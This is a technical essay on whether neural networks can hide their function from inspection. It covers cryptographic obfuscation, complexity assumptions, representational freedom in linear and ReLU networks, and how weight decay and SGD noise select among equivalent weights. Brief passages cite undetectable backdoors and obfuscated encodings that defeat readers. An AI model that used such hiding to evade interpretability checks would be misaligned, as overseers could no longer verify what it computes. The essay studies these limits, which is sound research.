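If P does not equal NP, reading an obfuscated program looks much harder. Suppose that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O exists, and that someone has an efficient test for obfuscated programs that always output 0. Let Z be a plain program that always outputs 0. The test accepts O(Z) at least half the time, and never accepts a program that outputs 1 on at least one input.

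For any formula φ, we can pad φ or Z until the two have the same size. If φ is unsatisfiable, it computes the same function as Z, so the test must accept O(φ) almost as often as O(Z). If φ is satisfiable, O(φ) outputs 1 on some input and the test never accepts it. We could therefore determine with near certainty whether φ is satisfiable by running the obfuscator and the test a few dozen times.

Most complexity theorists believe that no efficient algorithm, randomised or not, can do this for every formula. If they are right, the test for obfuscated zeros does not exist. An efficient obfuscator thus turns even the plain zero program into code that nobody can reliably certify as always outputting 0, and no general method can recover a plain version from such code. Premise 2 still holds, because the all-zero network is still in the fibre, but the fibre also contains encodings that meet only the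 first condition for readability.

This kind of hiding works only against readers with limited computing time. Impagliazzo and colleagues recount that Goldwasser and Rothblum used a related argument about satisfiability to show that an efficient obfuscator secure against unlimited analysis would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, to a finite number of levels. Most theorists believe the hierarchy is infinite, so practical obfuscation has to assume that some computations are infeasible. The undetectable backdoor of Christiano and colleagues, a worst-case result, depends on such assumptions.

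### Do the assumptions still hold?

For twenty years nobody knew how to build an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator on assumptions that cryptographers trusted. Jain, Lin and Sahai managed it in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021). Their construction is secure if four problems are hard:

- **Learning with errors (LWE):** recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations that are all slightly off.
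- **Learning parity with noise:** do the same when most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- **Local pseudorandom generators:** tell a truly random string from one that a simple rule has stretched out of a short random seed, where each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.
- **A problem on pairing-friendly elliptic curves:** this one is hard only if discrete logarithms on those curves are hard too.

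The same three researchers later removed the need for LWE. Each remaining problem must resist attacks that run in time 2^(n^ε), where n is the size of the problem and ε is some positive number, possibly very small.

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a famous hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a 3-CNF with n variables is satisfiable, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) even counts the inputs that satisfy the formula. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, is essentially

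2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

For large n, this exponent is smaller than cn for any fixed c, which refutes the hypothesis. But it eventually exceeds n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99, so it does not refute an assumption that rules out only attacks in time 2^(n^ε) for some small ε.

The new algorithm applies directly to one of the four problems. Each output bit of a local generator constrains a few bits of the seed, so finding the seed is a satisfiability problem of the kind the algorithm solves. The gain is far too small to break the assumption. A threat would be an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Fortnow writes that the OpenAI result doesn't come close to that.

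The algorithm gives no speed-up at realistic sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory. On the list of 60,000 requirements, it would try all 2^10,000 inputs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical satisfiability solvers use.

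Within a day, Rousseau (2026) had applied the technique to factoring in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, and further preprints gave subexponential algorithms for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), worked through one of these algorithms for P-256, a widely used curve. A single brute-force step would take far more computation than the entire best older attack, so Kanno saw no reason to lower the usual estimate of P-256's security. Subexponential attacks were already known for the pairing-friendly curves in the obfuscator, because a pairing converts the problem into one in a finite field, where faster methods have existed for decades.

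The case of LWE is similar. A month before the refutation, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave an algorithm that takes time 2^(Θ(n / ln ln n)) for certain ranges of the parameters. The divisor ln ln n is still below 3 when n is a million. In November, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at the cryptographer's prompting, extended the refutation's method to structured versions of LWE. The resulting attacks would beat standard ones only at astronomical sizes.

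Quantum computers are a more serious problem for this obfuscator. A large one could use Shor's algorithm (1994) to compute discrete logarithms efficiently, which would break the elliptic-curve assumption. Cryptographers usually turn to lattice problems such as LWE to resist quantum attacks. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a new theoretical attack on the structured lattices behind two current standards, though the standards remain secure. AI is now producing some of these results, so the list of trusted assumptions may change within a few years.

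Nobody can yet run the trusted obfuscation methods on a useful program. vitalik.eth.limo's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) estimates that they would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called diamond iO is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on assumptions that cryptographers have tested far less.

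## Does a simple function fix the network's internal representation?

Cryptographic obfuscation takes deliberate design. Even without it, a function may leave a network's hidden activity so free that a reader learns little by looking at it. Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how free it is in a two-layer linear network, which computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here W₁x is the hidden activity h, and the matrix W₂, called the readout, maps h to the output. The network has no biases or nonlinearities, so its function is a single matrix, W₂W₁.

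Take one input, one output and two hidden units, and let the only training example be the input 1 with the target 1. Call the hidden activity for that input h = (h₁, h₂) and the readout a = (a₁, a₂). The output is correct whenever

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ = 1

A network with hidden activity (1, 0) and readout (1, 0) copies its input to its output for every input, and so does one with hidden activity (100, −99) and readout (1, 1). Copying is about as simple as a function can be. But in the second network two large signals almost cancel, and someone looking at one unit alone would expect an output about a hundred times too large.

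Now ask for the smallest weight norm, the sum of the squares of all the weights. Since the input is 1, the incoming weights equal the hidden activity, and the norm is |h|² + |a|², where |h| and |a| are the lengths of the two vectors. It cannot fall below 2:

|h|² + |a|² ≥ 2|h||a| ≥ 2(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂) = 2

To reach a norm of 2, h and a must have the same length and direction, which makes them the same vector of length 1. This rules out the (100, −99) network, whose norm is 19,803, but the network could still use any vector of length 1, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8), since all of them give a norm of 2.

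### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues sort the weight settings with the lowest possible training error into four classes, according to what else they minimise. The two-unit example is too small to separate all four classes, so the table uses a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The network computes a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and its only training example is the input (2, 0) with the target 2. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

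| Class | Minimises, besides the training error | Weights in the example | Function on input directions absent from training | Similarities between hidden activities on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | aw₁ = 1, any w₂ | free | almost free |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖², the function norm | aw₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 | fixed | almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a = 2w₁ = ±√2, any w₂ | free | fixed |
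| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a = w₁ = ±1, w₂ = 0 | fixed | fixed |

In the training data, x₂ is always zero, so a general solution can depend on it in any way. A least-squares solution has to ignore x₂, so its output is always x₁. Its representation is still arbitrary, because a could be 1,000 and w₁ 0.001, or the reverse. A minimum representation-norm solution balances the hidden activity against the readout, giving each a size of √2. This fixes the representation of the training data, but w₂ is free again, so the function is unpredictable when x₂ is nonzero.

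All four classes lie within the general solutions, and every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution. The minimum representation-norm class overlaps with the least-squares class (at w₂ = 0 in the example), but not all of it lies within that class. It coincides with the minimum weight-norm class when the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equal in scale.

Larger networks also have freedom in how they represent input directions that vary in the training data but are irrelevant to the target. General and least-squares solutions can carry these directions into the hidden layer, and even mix them with relevant ones, as long as the readout cancels their effect. Both minimum-norm classes remove them from the representation of the training data. This matters to anyone interpreting the hidden layer, because irrelevant activity there looks just like activity the network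 uses.

### An elephant in the hidden layer

The last column of the table concerns the representational similarity matrix, which contains the inner product of the hidden activities for every pair of training inputs (multiply them unit by unit and add up the results). Applying the same rotation or reflection to the hidden activity for every input leaves the matrix unchanged. Braun and colleagues call a representation "task-specific" if the training data determine this matrix, and "task-agnostic" if the matrix depends on the particular choice of input weights.

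Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with 16 items, such as a pea, that belong to a tree of categories. The network receives each item as a list of random numbers, and its 31 outputs give the item's place in the tree. For example, a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The hidden layer has 16 units, so its activity for all the items forms a 16-by-16 grid. Braun and colleagues found a least-squares solution in which this grid is a picture of an elephant. This is possible because the 16 random inputs are linearly independent, so W₁ can map them to any 16 patterns of activity. If those patterns are also linearly independent, some W₂ can map them to the right outputs.

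The elephant's similarity matrix has a lot of structure, but none of it reflects the tree. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items are more similar the closer they are in the tree. The minimum weight-norm solutions mix the tree structure with chance similarities between the random inputs. So even two principled choices of which norm to minimize can fix different representations for the same function.

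This freedom also undermines some standard ways of studying networks. Braun and colleagues let the weights of a small network wander at random among solutions to the same task. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity quickly became useless, although the network still solved the task. When they tried to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, their success depended mainly on which classes the two solutions belonged to, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

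### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Requiring the network to generalise well does not fix its representation. Braun and colleagues derived which solutions to the training task do best on a second dataset. These solutions compute the least-squares function plus an adjustment along input directions absent from the training data. This constrains only the product W₂W₁ and still permits task-agnostic representations.

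Robustness to noisy inputs does no better. If independent random errors with variance σ² disturb each input, the expected loss is

(σ²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant

The least-squares solutions minimise this, however they divide the product between the two matrices.

Tests with held-out data or noisy inputs measure only a network's outputs. Equivalent weight settings give the same output on every input, so no such test can favour one over another. The bias towards functions that generalise, which the sampling experiments with random weights measured, therefore does not support premise 3. This argument depends little on linearity.

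Noise in the weights is different, because it disturbs the two matrices separately. In the two-unit network, add an independent random error with variance σ² to each of the four weights. The expected squared error on the training example is then

σ²(|h|² + |a|²) + 2σ⁴

With σ = 0.01, this is about 1.98 for the (100, −99) network, which is far too large when the target is 1, and about 0.0002 for a minimum-norm network. With exact weights, however, the two networks give the same output for every input.

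Braun and colleagues prove the general result. If the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the expected loss is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant) / 2P

where P is the number of training examples. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it, so robustness to weight noise fixes the hidden activity on the training data up to a rotation or reflection. When noise affects both inputs and weights, the same holds for whitened inputs. For other inputs, the best solutions depend on the input statistics in a way that Braun and colleagues do not characterise.

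The theorems characterize which weight settings would survive noise. They don't describe training or assume that any learning algorithm searches for those settings. On training, Braun and colleagues note only that their results are compatible with the view that gradient descent is inherently biased toward low-norm solutions.

### Does it hold for nonlinear networks?

Nobody has a complete list of solutions for general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments. They trained relu networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to recognise MNIST digits. Training from small random weights produced a task-specific representation, in which the similarity matrix groups the images by digit. They then altered one such network so that the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's label for any training image.

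That is agreement only on the training data, and even there the scores behind the labels may have changed. A stricter experiment rewrote the network while keeping its function exactly the same, and this too could make the similarity matrix task-agnostic.

For the noise tests, Braun and colleagues trained networks from eight random initialisations and rewrote each in four ways. Three appeared in the |x| example: rescaling units, adding unused units and duplicating units. The fourth changes the incoming weights along input directions that never occur in the training data, such as pixels that are blank in every image.

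Braun and colleagues treat all four kinds of rewrite as preserving the function, but changing the weights on blank pixels preserves it only for inputs where those pixels stay blank. The results fit this distinction. Under input noise, which lights up the blank pixels, only the networks with altered weights on those pixels got worse. Weight noise did not affect these networks, but the other three kinds lost accuracy faster than the original networks. With almost no noise, none of the rewrites raised the test error.

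Duplicating a unit did the least damage under weight noise, and a small calculation explains why. Two copies, each with half the original outgoing weight, average out the errors in their incoming weights, though the second copy adds another noisy outgoing weight. An unused unit has no such advantage, and once noise makes its outgoing weight nonzero, its irrelevant activity affects the output.

Theiss and colleagues have since developed theory for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit contributes separately to the similarity matrix. Some contributions are essential, meaning that every version of the function reachable through the known symmetries includes them in some form. Others are auxiliary and come from units whose effects on the output cancel. In a ReLU network, rescaling can make any contribution arbitrarily large or small, so the auxiliary contributions can far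 outweigh the essential ones.

A wider hidden layer allows more similarity matrices for the same function. Theiss and colleagues measure how well a network's similarity matrix correlates with a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings. As the layer widens, the range of correlations possible for a single function grows until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function. For P inputs in general position (none is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), the range runs from almost −1 to almost 1 once the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more units than are needed to compute the function. For ten images of digits, that is 44 extra units. The extra units in a wide enough network can therefore obscure any trace that a simple function leaves in the similarity matrix.

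Minimizing the weight norm constrains the representation too, by eliminating the auxiliary contributions and weighting each essential one by its share in the function. Under some further conditions, which the absolute value function meets, it leaves only one possible similarity matrix at any width. The two-unit version of |x| has a weight norm of 4, the minimum, while the six-unit version has a norm of about 89. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their symmetries reach every implementation of a function, and their theory covers only networks with one hidden layer.

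Evidence from trained networks with more layers points the same way but relies on looser definitions. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They trained a connector from a layer of one network to the later part of another and measured how much accuracy remained. Layers with similar activity were almost always interchangeable in this sense, but many interchangeable layers had quite dissimilar activity. Being interchangeable for a classification task is a much weaker condition than computing the same function, so these results show variety among networks that perform the same task, not within one fibre.

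### When the outputs do fix the last layer

The final hidden layer is an exception to this freedom. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two language models give identical output scores on all inputs, their final hidden layers differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). The theorem assumes that the two layers have the same number of dimensions, that the hidden activity spans all of them, and that the readout loses none of them.

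A language model can meet these conditions because it has so many outputs. GPT-2, for example, scores about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a final hidden layer with far fewer dimensions, and those scores contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden activity. The MNIST networks have only 10 outputs for 1,024 hidden units, so most of the hidden activity can't be reconstructed from the outputs.

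But an affine map can change a representation a lot. In the task with the tree of categories, there are more outputs than hidden units, and the elephant representation is an invertible linear transformation of the one that reflects the tree. A linear decoder that works on one has an exact counterpart on the other. This helps someone who already knows what to look for, but the guarantee is of very little use for seeing what individual units do. It also covers only the final hidden layer, and most of a language model's computation happens before that.

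Real models never agree exactly, which weakens the exception further. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close, by the usual measure of average divergence, but whose hidden activity is not related by any linear map. In each model, every label has a direction in the hidden space, and inputs cluster around the direction of their label. The second model uses the same directions but shuffles which label gets which. If both models are very confident, each gives nearly all the probability to the right label, so the shuffle affects only the tiny probabilities of wrong labels.

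In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations, even after allowing for linear maps between them. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. Lee and Kondor have an approximate version of their theorem, but it requires the raw scores to agree closely, and how much that agreement guarantees depends on the readout.

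### Can a fixed representation still be hard to read?

Even if training did find the minimum weight norm, this would fix the similarity matrix of a linear network but leave the individual units arbitrary, because rotating the hidden activity doesn't change the norm. With two hidden units, for example, one solution puts the whole signal in one unit, (1, 0), and another with the same norm spreads it over both, (0.6, 0.8). In the task with the tree, the hidden activity of both minimum-norm classes looks like noise, and the tree appears only when the items are compared with one another.

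Relu networks are better off in this respect, because relu acts on each unit separately and a rotation would usually change the function. In a minimum-norm version of |x|, every active unit responds to one half of the number line. The network can still contain duplicate units, since two units that each compute relu(x/√2)/√2 can replace relu(x) without changing the function or the weight norm. A reader can merge these easily. The harder problem is that a single unit may respond to a mixture of several factors, which a low weight norm does not prevent.

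The units' nonlinearity also affects the representation. van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, analysed wide networks that learn strong, task-dependent features. Linear units gave a graded code, while nonlinear units gave either a redundant code, in which many units carry the same signal, or a sparse one. In the linear case, the average prediction was the same as if the hidden layer had learned no features.

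Getting one factor per unit seems to require further conditions. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) shows that units tend to become selective for single factors if their activity cannot be negative and training also penalizes the energy it uses. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives when this happens. Suppose two factors each range from −1 to 1. A unit that encodes their sum needs a bias of 2 to stay nonnegative when both factors are at their lowest, which gives a squared-bias penalty of 4. Two separate units need a bias of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2, so training favors one factor per unit. But if the two factors are never both low in the data, the mixed unit needs a smaller bias and may have the lower penalty. In one pair of experiments, removing a single datapoint changed the code from one factor per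 unit to a mixed one.

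## Which equivalent weight settings does gradient descent favour?

All equivalent weight settings have the same loss, so the loss alone does not favour the one with the lowest norm. Any preference among them has to come from the training procedure.

### A quantity that gradient flow cannot change

Take one relu unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a. Scaling w and b up by a tiny fraction and a down by the same fraction leaves the function alone, so it leaves the loss alone too. The slopes must therefore cancel in that direction:

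w·∂L/∂w + b·∂L/∂b − a·∂L/∂a = 0

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which every weight changes at a rate equal to minus its slope. Hence

d/dt (|w|² + b² − a²) = −2(w·∂L/∂w + b·∂L/∂b − a·∂L/∂a) = 0

For each hidden unit in a relu network, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this for networks of any depth in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*.

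The difference w² − a² is 0 for relu(x) and 16 − 1/16, or about 15.94, for relu(4x)/4. Gradient flow preserves this difference, so it can never turn one into the other, and which one it reaches depends on the starting weights. Suppose a single unit learns the positive half of |x| with its bias held at 0. If it starts with w = 0.01 and a = 0.005, the difference is 0.000075, and both weights end within 0.00002 of 1. If it starts with w = 4 and a = 0.1, it ends at w = 4.007 and a = 0.2496, which is almost exactly relu(4x)/4.

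### Small and large starting weights

Small starting weights thus lead to balanced units, whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal size. But a balanced unit can still have large weights, and another unit can cancel its output.

In linear networks, the conservation law rules this out. Du and colleagues show that gradient flow in these networks conserves every entry of the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, including those that compare two different units. If the two-unit network with hidden activity (100, −99) is rescaled to activity (10, −9.95) with readout (10, 9.95), each unit is balanced, but the entry that compares the two is about −199. Training that starts with weights near zero keeps that entry near zero, so it cannot reach these weights. This argument does not apply to relu networks. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*,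 report that a two-layer relu network in general conserves only one quantity per hidden unit.

What happens to a cancelling pair in a relu network then depends on the slopes. The equations in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) make a small case solvable. With one input and no biases, each unit obeys

da/dt = D·w and dw/dt = D·a

where D measures the remaining error and is the same for all units that respond to the same inputs. Let two balanced units both respond to positive x, one adding to the output (w = a = p) and one subtracting from it (w = n, a = −n). Then p grows at rate D while n shrinks at rate D, so whatever factor multiplies p also divides n. The pair computes (p² − n²)·x, and the target is x.

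- If p and n both start at 0.01, p grows a hundredfold to 1 and n shrinks to 0.0001. The subtracting unit has all but vanished.
- If both start at 10, p² only has to rise from 100 to 100.5 while n² falls to 99.5. The network fits the data perfectly with two huge signals that almost cancel.

By contrast, two units that both add to the output grow together. If they start equal and small, each ends at 1/√2. So, at least in this example, small starting weights produce duplicates but suppress cancellation. Large starting weights preserve any cancellation that was present at random initialisation.

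For a network with a single hidden relu unit, *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that balance is the only bias of gradient flow that any penalty function on the weights could express. The claim that gradient flow implicitly minimises the weight norm is therefore too strong.

### What weight decay removes

Weight decay adds (λ/2) times the weight norm to the loss, so every weight also shrinks at rate λ. If Q is the difference |w|² + b² − a², the calculation above becomes

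dQ/dt = −2λQ, so Q(t) = Q(0)·e^(−2λt)

With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, Q halves about every 3,500 steps, so the initial imbalance in the network's units gradually fades. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same exponential decay between the layers of deep linear networks, and *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) notes that once units in a two-layer relu network are balanced, they stay balanced.

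Weight decay does more than balance units. A unit's strength is the size of its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector, including the bias. Rescaling a unit doesn't change its strength, and its contribution to the weight norm is at least twice its strength, and exactly twice when the unit is balanced. The table gives the norm of several versions of |x| as written, and again after rescaling every unit to minimise its contribution.

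| Version of \|x\| | Norm as written | Norm after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x) + relu(−x) | 4 | 4 |
| relu(4x)/4 + relu(−x) | 18.06 | 4 |
| relu(x)/2 + relu(x)/2 + relu(−x) | 4.5 | 4 |
| 7·relu(x) − 6·relu(x) + relu(−x) | 89 | 28 |
| Plain version and the unused unit 0·relu(3x + 1) | 14 | 4 (in the limit) |
| Plain version and the pair relu(5x − 2) − relu(5x − 2) | 64 | 25.5 |
| 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1) + relu(1 − x) − 1 | 12 | 10.7 |

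Weight decay removes unused units and cancelling pairs without meeting a barrier. Both members of a pair can shrink together, keeping their combined output at zero while the norm steadily falls. Weight decay does not reduce the number of duplicates, since one unit of strength 1 and ten units of strength 1/10 both have a penalty of 2.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the norm cannot get stuck partway down in tree tensor networks, which join maps with several inputs into a tree and include deep linear networks as a special case. If no small change to the weights can lower the norm without changing the function, the weights already have the lowest norm of all equivalent settings. This lowest-norm setting is unique up to rotations and reflections. The uniqueness proof needs the tree structure and fails for networks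 with loops, so it gives no guarantee for relu networks.

### Large steps and noisy slopes

Real training takes finite steps, so with a learning rate of η, gradient descent overshoots and oscillates along any direction where the loss curves more sharply than 2/η. Neural networks often train right at this limit, known as the edge of stability. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analyse the smallest case, where two weights u and v must multiply to a target y. While the weights oscillate, the difference between u² and v² shrinks towards zero, but it stops changing once the oscillation stops. Large steps therefore rule out the most lopsided solutions but don't necessarily make the weights equal in size. For example, with y = 1 and η = 0.2, the solution u = 4, v = 1/4 is too sharp to be stable. Its difference of 15.94 has to fall to 9.80 or less, but it may then stay at 9.80.

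Noise goes further. The slopes that SGD computes keep fluctuating from batch to batch, even when their average is zero. To a first approximation, as Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, explain, gradient descent with finite steps acts like gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty:

L + (η/4)·|∇L|²

For SGD, the penalty averages the squared slopes of the individual batches. Suppose a unit responds to an input x, and noise in the label leaves an error e. The slope for a is e·w·x and the slope for w is e·a·x, so the penalty is proportional to

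e²x²(w² + a²)

The factor w² + a² is 16.06 for relu(4x)/4 and 2 for relu(x). The curvature of the loss is also proportional to this factor, so here the noise moves the weights along the line of equivalent settings to the flattest point.

In relu(4x)/4, the random kicks to the outgoing weight a are 16 times as large as those to the incoming weight w. Random kicks raise a weight's expected square, so a² grows faster than w², while the loss pulls the product a·w back to 1. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that each line of equivalent settings has exactly one point where the kicks balance, for rescaling and similar symmetries, as long as the noise does not vanish. The drift leads to that point from any start. In a matrix factorisation experiment from the paper, SGD ended where the theory predicted, whereas gradient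 descent from the same initial weights ended far away.

This result describes how the weights drift toward the favoured settings, which the theorem on weight noise by Braun and colleagues does not. But the drift is slow when the learning rate is small or the batches are large, and it stops if the network fits every example perfectly, because then every slope is zero.

Noise does not always lead to flatter solutions either. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang derive a formula for SGD's preferred solution in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). According to this formula, if a two-layer linear network learns to copy two inputs, with a noise variance of 1 on one label and 0.01 on the other, SGD's preferred solution has a total curvature of about 18.7, while the flattest equivalent has 8. They conclude that SGD has "no inherent preference for flatter minima". SGD reduces how much the gradients fluctuate, which favours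 the flattest solution only when the noise is evenly spread.

### One function, and one representation

*Neural Thermodynamics* uses the same theory to prove a theorem about the representations in two deep linear networks, which may differ in width, depth and any linear transformation of their input data. If both networks reach the lowest loss and, among the solutions with that loss, the smallest average squared slope, then every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale.

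The proof stretches a hidden layer in some direction and undoes the stretch in the next layer. The function stays the same, but one layer's slopes shrink while the other's grow, and their total has a single minimum. Applying this argument to every direction determines both weight matrices except for a rotation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025), an exposition of the theorem, points out that all the competing solutions compute the same mapping and that almost none of them match in this way. The theorem is therefore about p(θ | f), the factor on which premise 3 depends, and does not involve the simplicity of the function.

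Weight decay selects a different representation. Suppose a network has to output two independent signals, the first ten times as large as the second, with equal label noise on both. In one version of the data, the inputs are the signals themselves. In the other, the inputs are the signals rescaled to equal size, so the network has to restore the original sizes. The table shows how many times larger the first signal is than the second in the hidden layer.

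| Selection by | Inputs at original size | Inputs rescaled to equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest weight norm | 10 | 3.16 |
| Smallest squared slopes | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Under weight decay, the learned representation depends on how the inputs are encoded, whereas under noise it doesn't. Training in practice usually involves both, and the resulting representation is a compromise between the two.

How much of this would help a reader? A representation that recurs across networks is worth having, since a method that works on one should carry over to others. But recurring is not the same as being readable. In the solutions that the theorem picks out, the first and last layers do nearly all the work and the layers in between only rotate. *Learning the identity* (2026) finds the same structure when the target is the simplest possible, a copy of the input: the interior layers become multiples of rotations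 or reflections. The penalty depends only on the length of the slope vector, which a rotation leaves alone, so it cannot line up the signals with individual units. (Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, breaks the rotation symmetry too, though this doesn't establish that the resulting units are any clearer.)

The theorem also describes the minimum of a modified loss but does not prove that SGD reaches it. Ziyin and Chuang list six things that spoil the match, including weight decay, differences in the data and the edge of stability. They cite a score of about 0.2 for real models, where 1 is a perfect match.

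### Would these pressures dismantle an obfuscated encoding?

Obfuscated encodings need extra machinery and look fragile, so weight decay and noise should work against them. The network that always outputs 0 by checking 60,000 random requirements is a good test, because a network with all its weights set to zero computes the same function and has a norm of 0.

Its own norm is about 300,000, and rescaling units lowers that only to about 240,000. Weight decay can also take the network apart smoothly. Multiply every weight by a factor s. A typical input fails one requirement in eight, or 7,500 of them, so the output unit now receives

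s − 7,500·s²

This stays at or below zero, and the output stays at 0, until s falls to 1/7,500, when the norm is about 0.005. An input that fails far fewer requirements would get a small positive output sooner. So the half of the inference about size is well supported here.

The half of the argument about fragility fails. On a typical input, the original network's output unit is inactive, with its input thousands below the threshold for turning on. Small errors in the weights therefore don't change the output, and all the slopes are zero, so noise in them has no effect. Without weight decay, training would not change this network. More generally, a designer can build a circuit in which each step corrects small errors from the previous one, as in digital electronics, so an unreadable mechanism can be as robust as a readable one.

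Even the argument from size applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The weight norm adds up the strengths of units and doesn't measure how hard they are to understand. The argument is most convincing against full cryptographic obfuscation. A network's running time grows with its size, and the trusted constructions would take longer to run than the universe will last, so a network that answers in seconds is too small to contain one. The argument is much weaker against a tangled mechanism that needs little computation.

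### Economy can also make weights harder to read

Weight decay sometimes favours units that mix inputs, because they can compute the same function with a smaller weight norm. For example, a network can add two inputs that are never negative, such as the brightness of two pixels, with either two units, relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), or one unit, relu(x₁ + x₂). The two units have a squared norm of 4. The single unit has a squared norm of 2√2, or about 2.83, once its input and output weights are rescaled to have equal norms.

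Limited width adds a stronger pressure. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "is written in French". Two features that are rarely present together can share one dimension:

h = f₁ − f₂, with relu(h) as the readout for f₁ and relu(−h) for f₂

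If only one feature is present, both readouts are right. If both are present at equal strength, h is 0 and the network misses both. When each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, the two occur together in one input in 10,000. This arrangement has a weight norm of 4, the same as giving each feature its own dimension, so weight decay does not penalise it more. It also frees a dimension for something else.

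On its own, h stands for two unrelated things. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, even though the relu readouts become nearly perfect as the features get rarer. In a layer with thousands of features, their directions overlap in many combinations. The features are tangled but not obfuscated, because methods that look for sparse combinations can recover them from a far narrower layer than a linear readout can, as Shi and colleagues note. But those guarantees assume that we know the features' directions, and in a trained network we usually don't. A preference for economical weights therefore removes the clutter in the six-unit version of |x| but can introduce a kind of mixing that the two-unit version doesn't have.

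### Hard functions and obfuscated easy ones

A different argument against obfuscation is that gradient descent could not find obfuscated weights. The argument starts from functions that networks can express but not learn. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs from some chosen subset are on. A relu network of modest width can compute any parity. But two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong guess at the subset reveals almost nothing about the right one. Kearns proved that no efficient method can learn parities from averages over the data alone, and the slopes in gradient descent are such averages. Gradient descent fails to learn pseudorandom functions for a similar reason.

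One conjecture about the cause is that the loss oscillates wildly around weights that encode a pseudorandom function, so gradient descent gets stuck in local minima or wanders for an exponentially long time. Tree tensor networks can express every parity, and Furman and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that any local minimum with the lowest norm among its equivalents fits the target exactly. The difficulty they find is that the loss can be very flat. At one halfway point in learning the parity of 64 inputs, a move of length r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r³³, so a small step barely lowers it. This example leaves the conjecture open, because it covers one function in one family of models and parity is not pseudorandom, but it does show that a function can be hard to learn even without many bad local minima.

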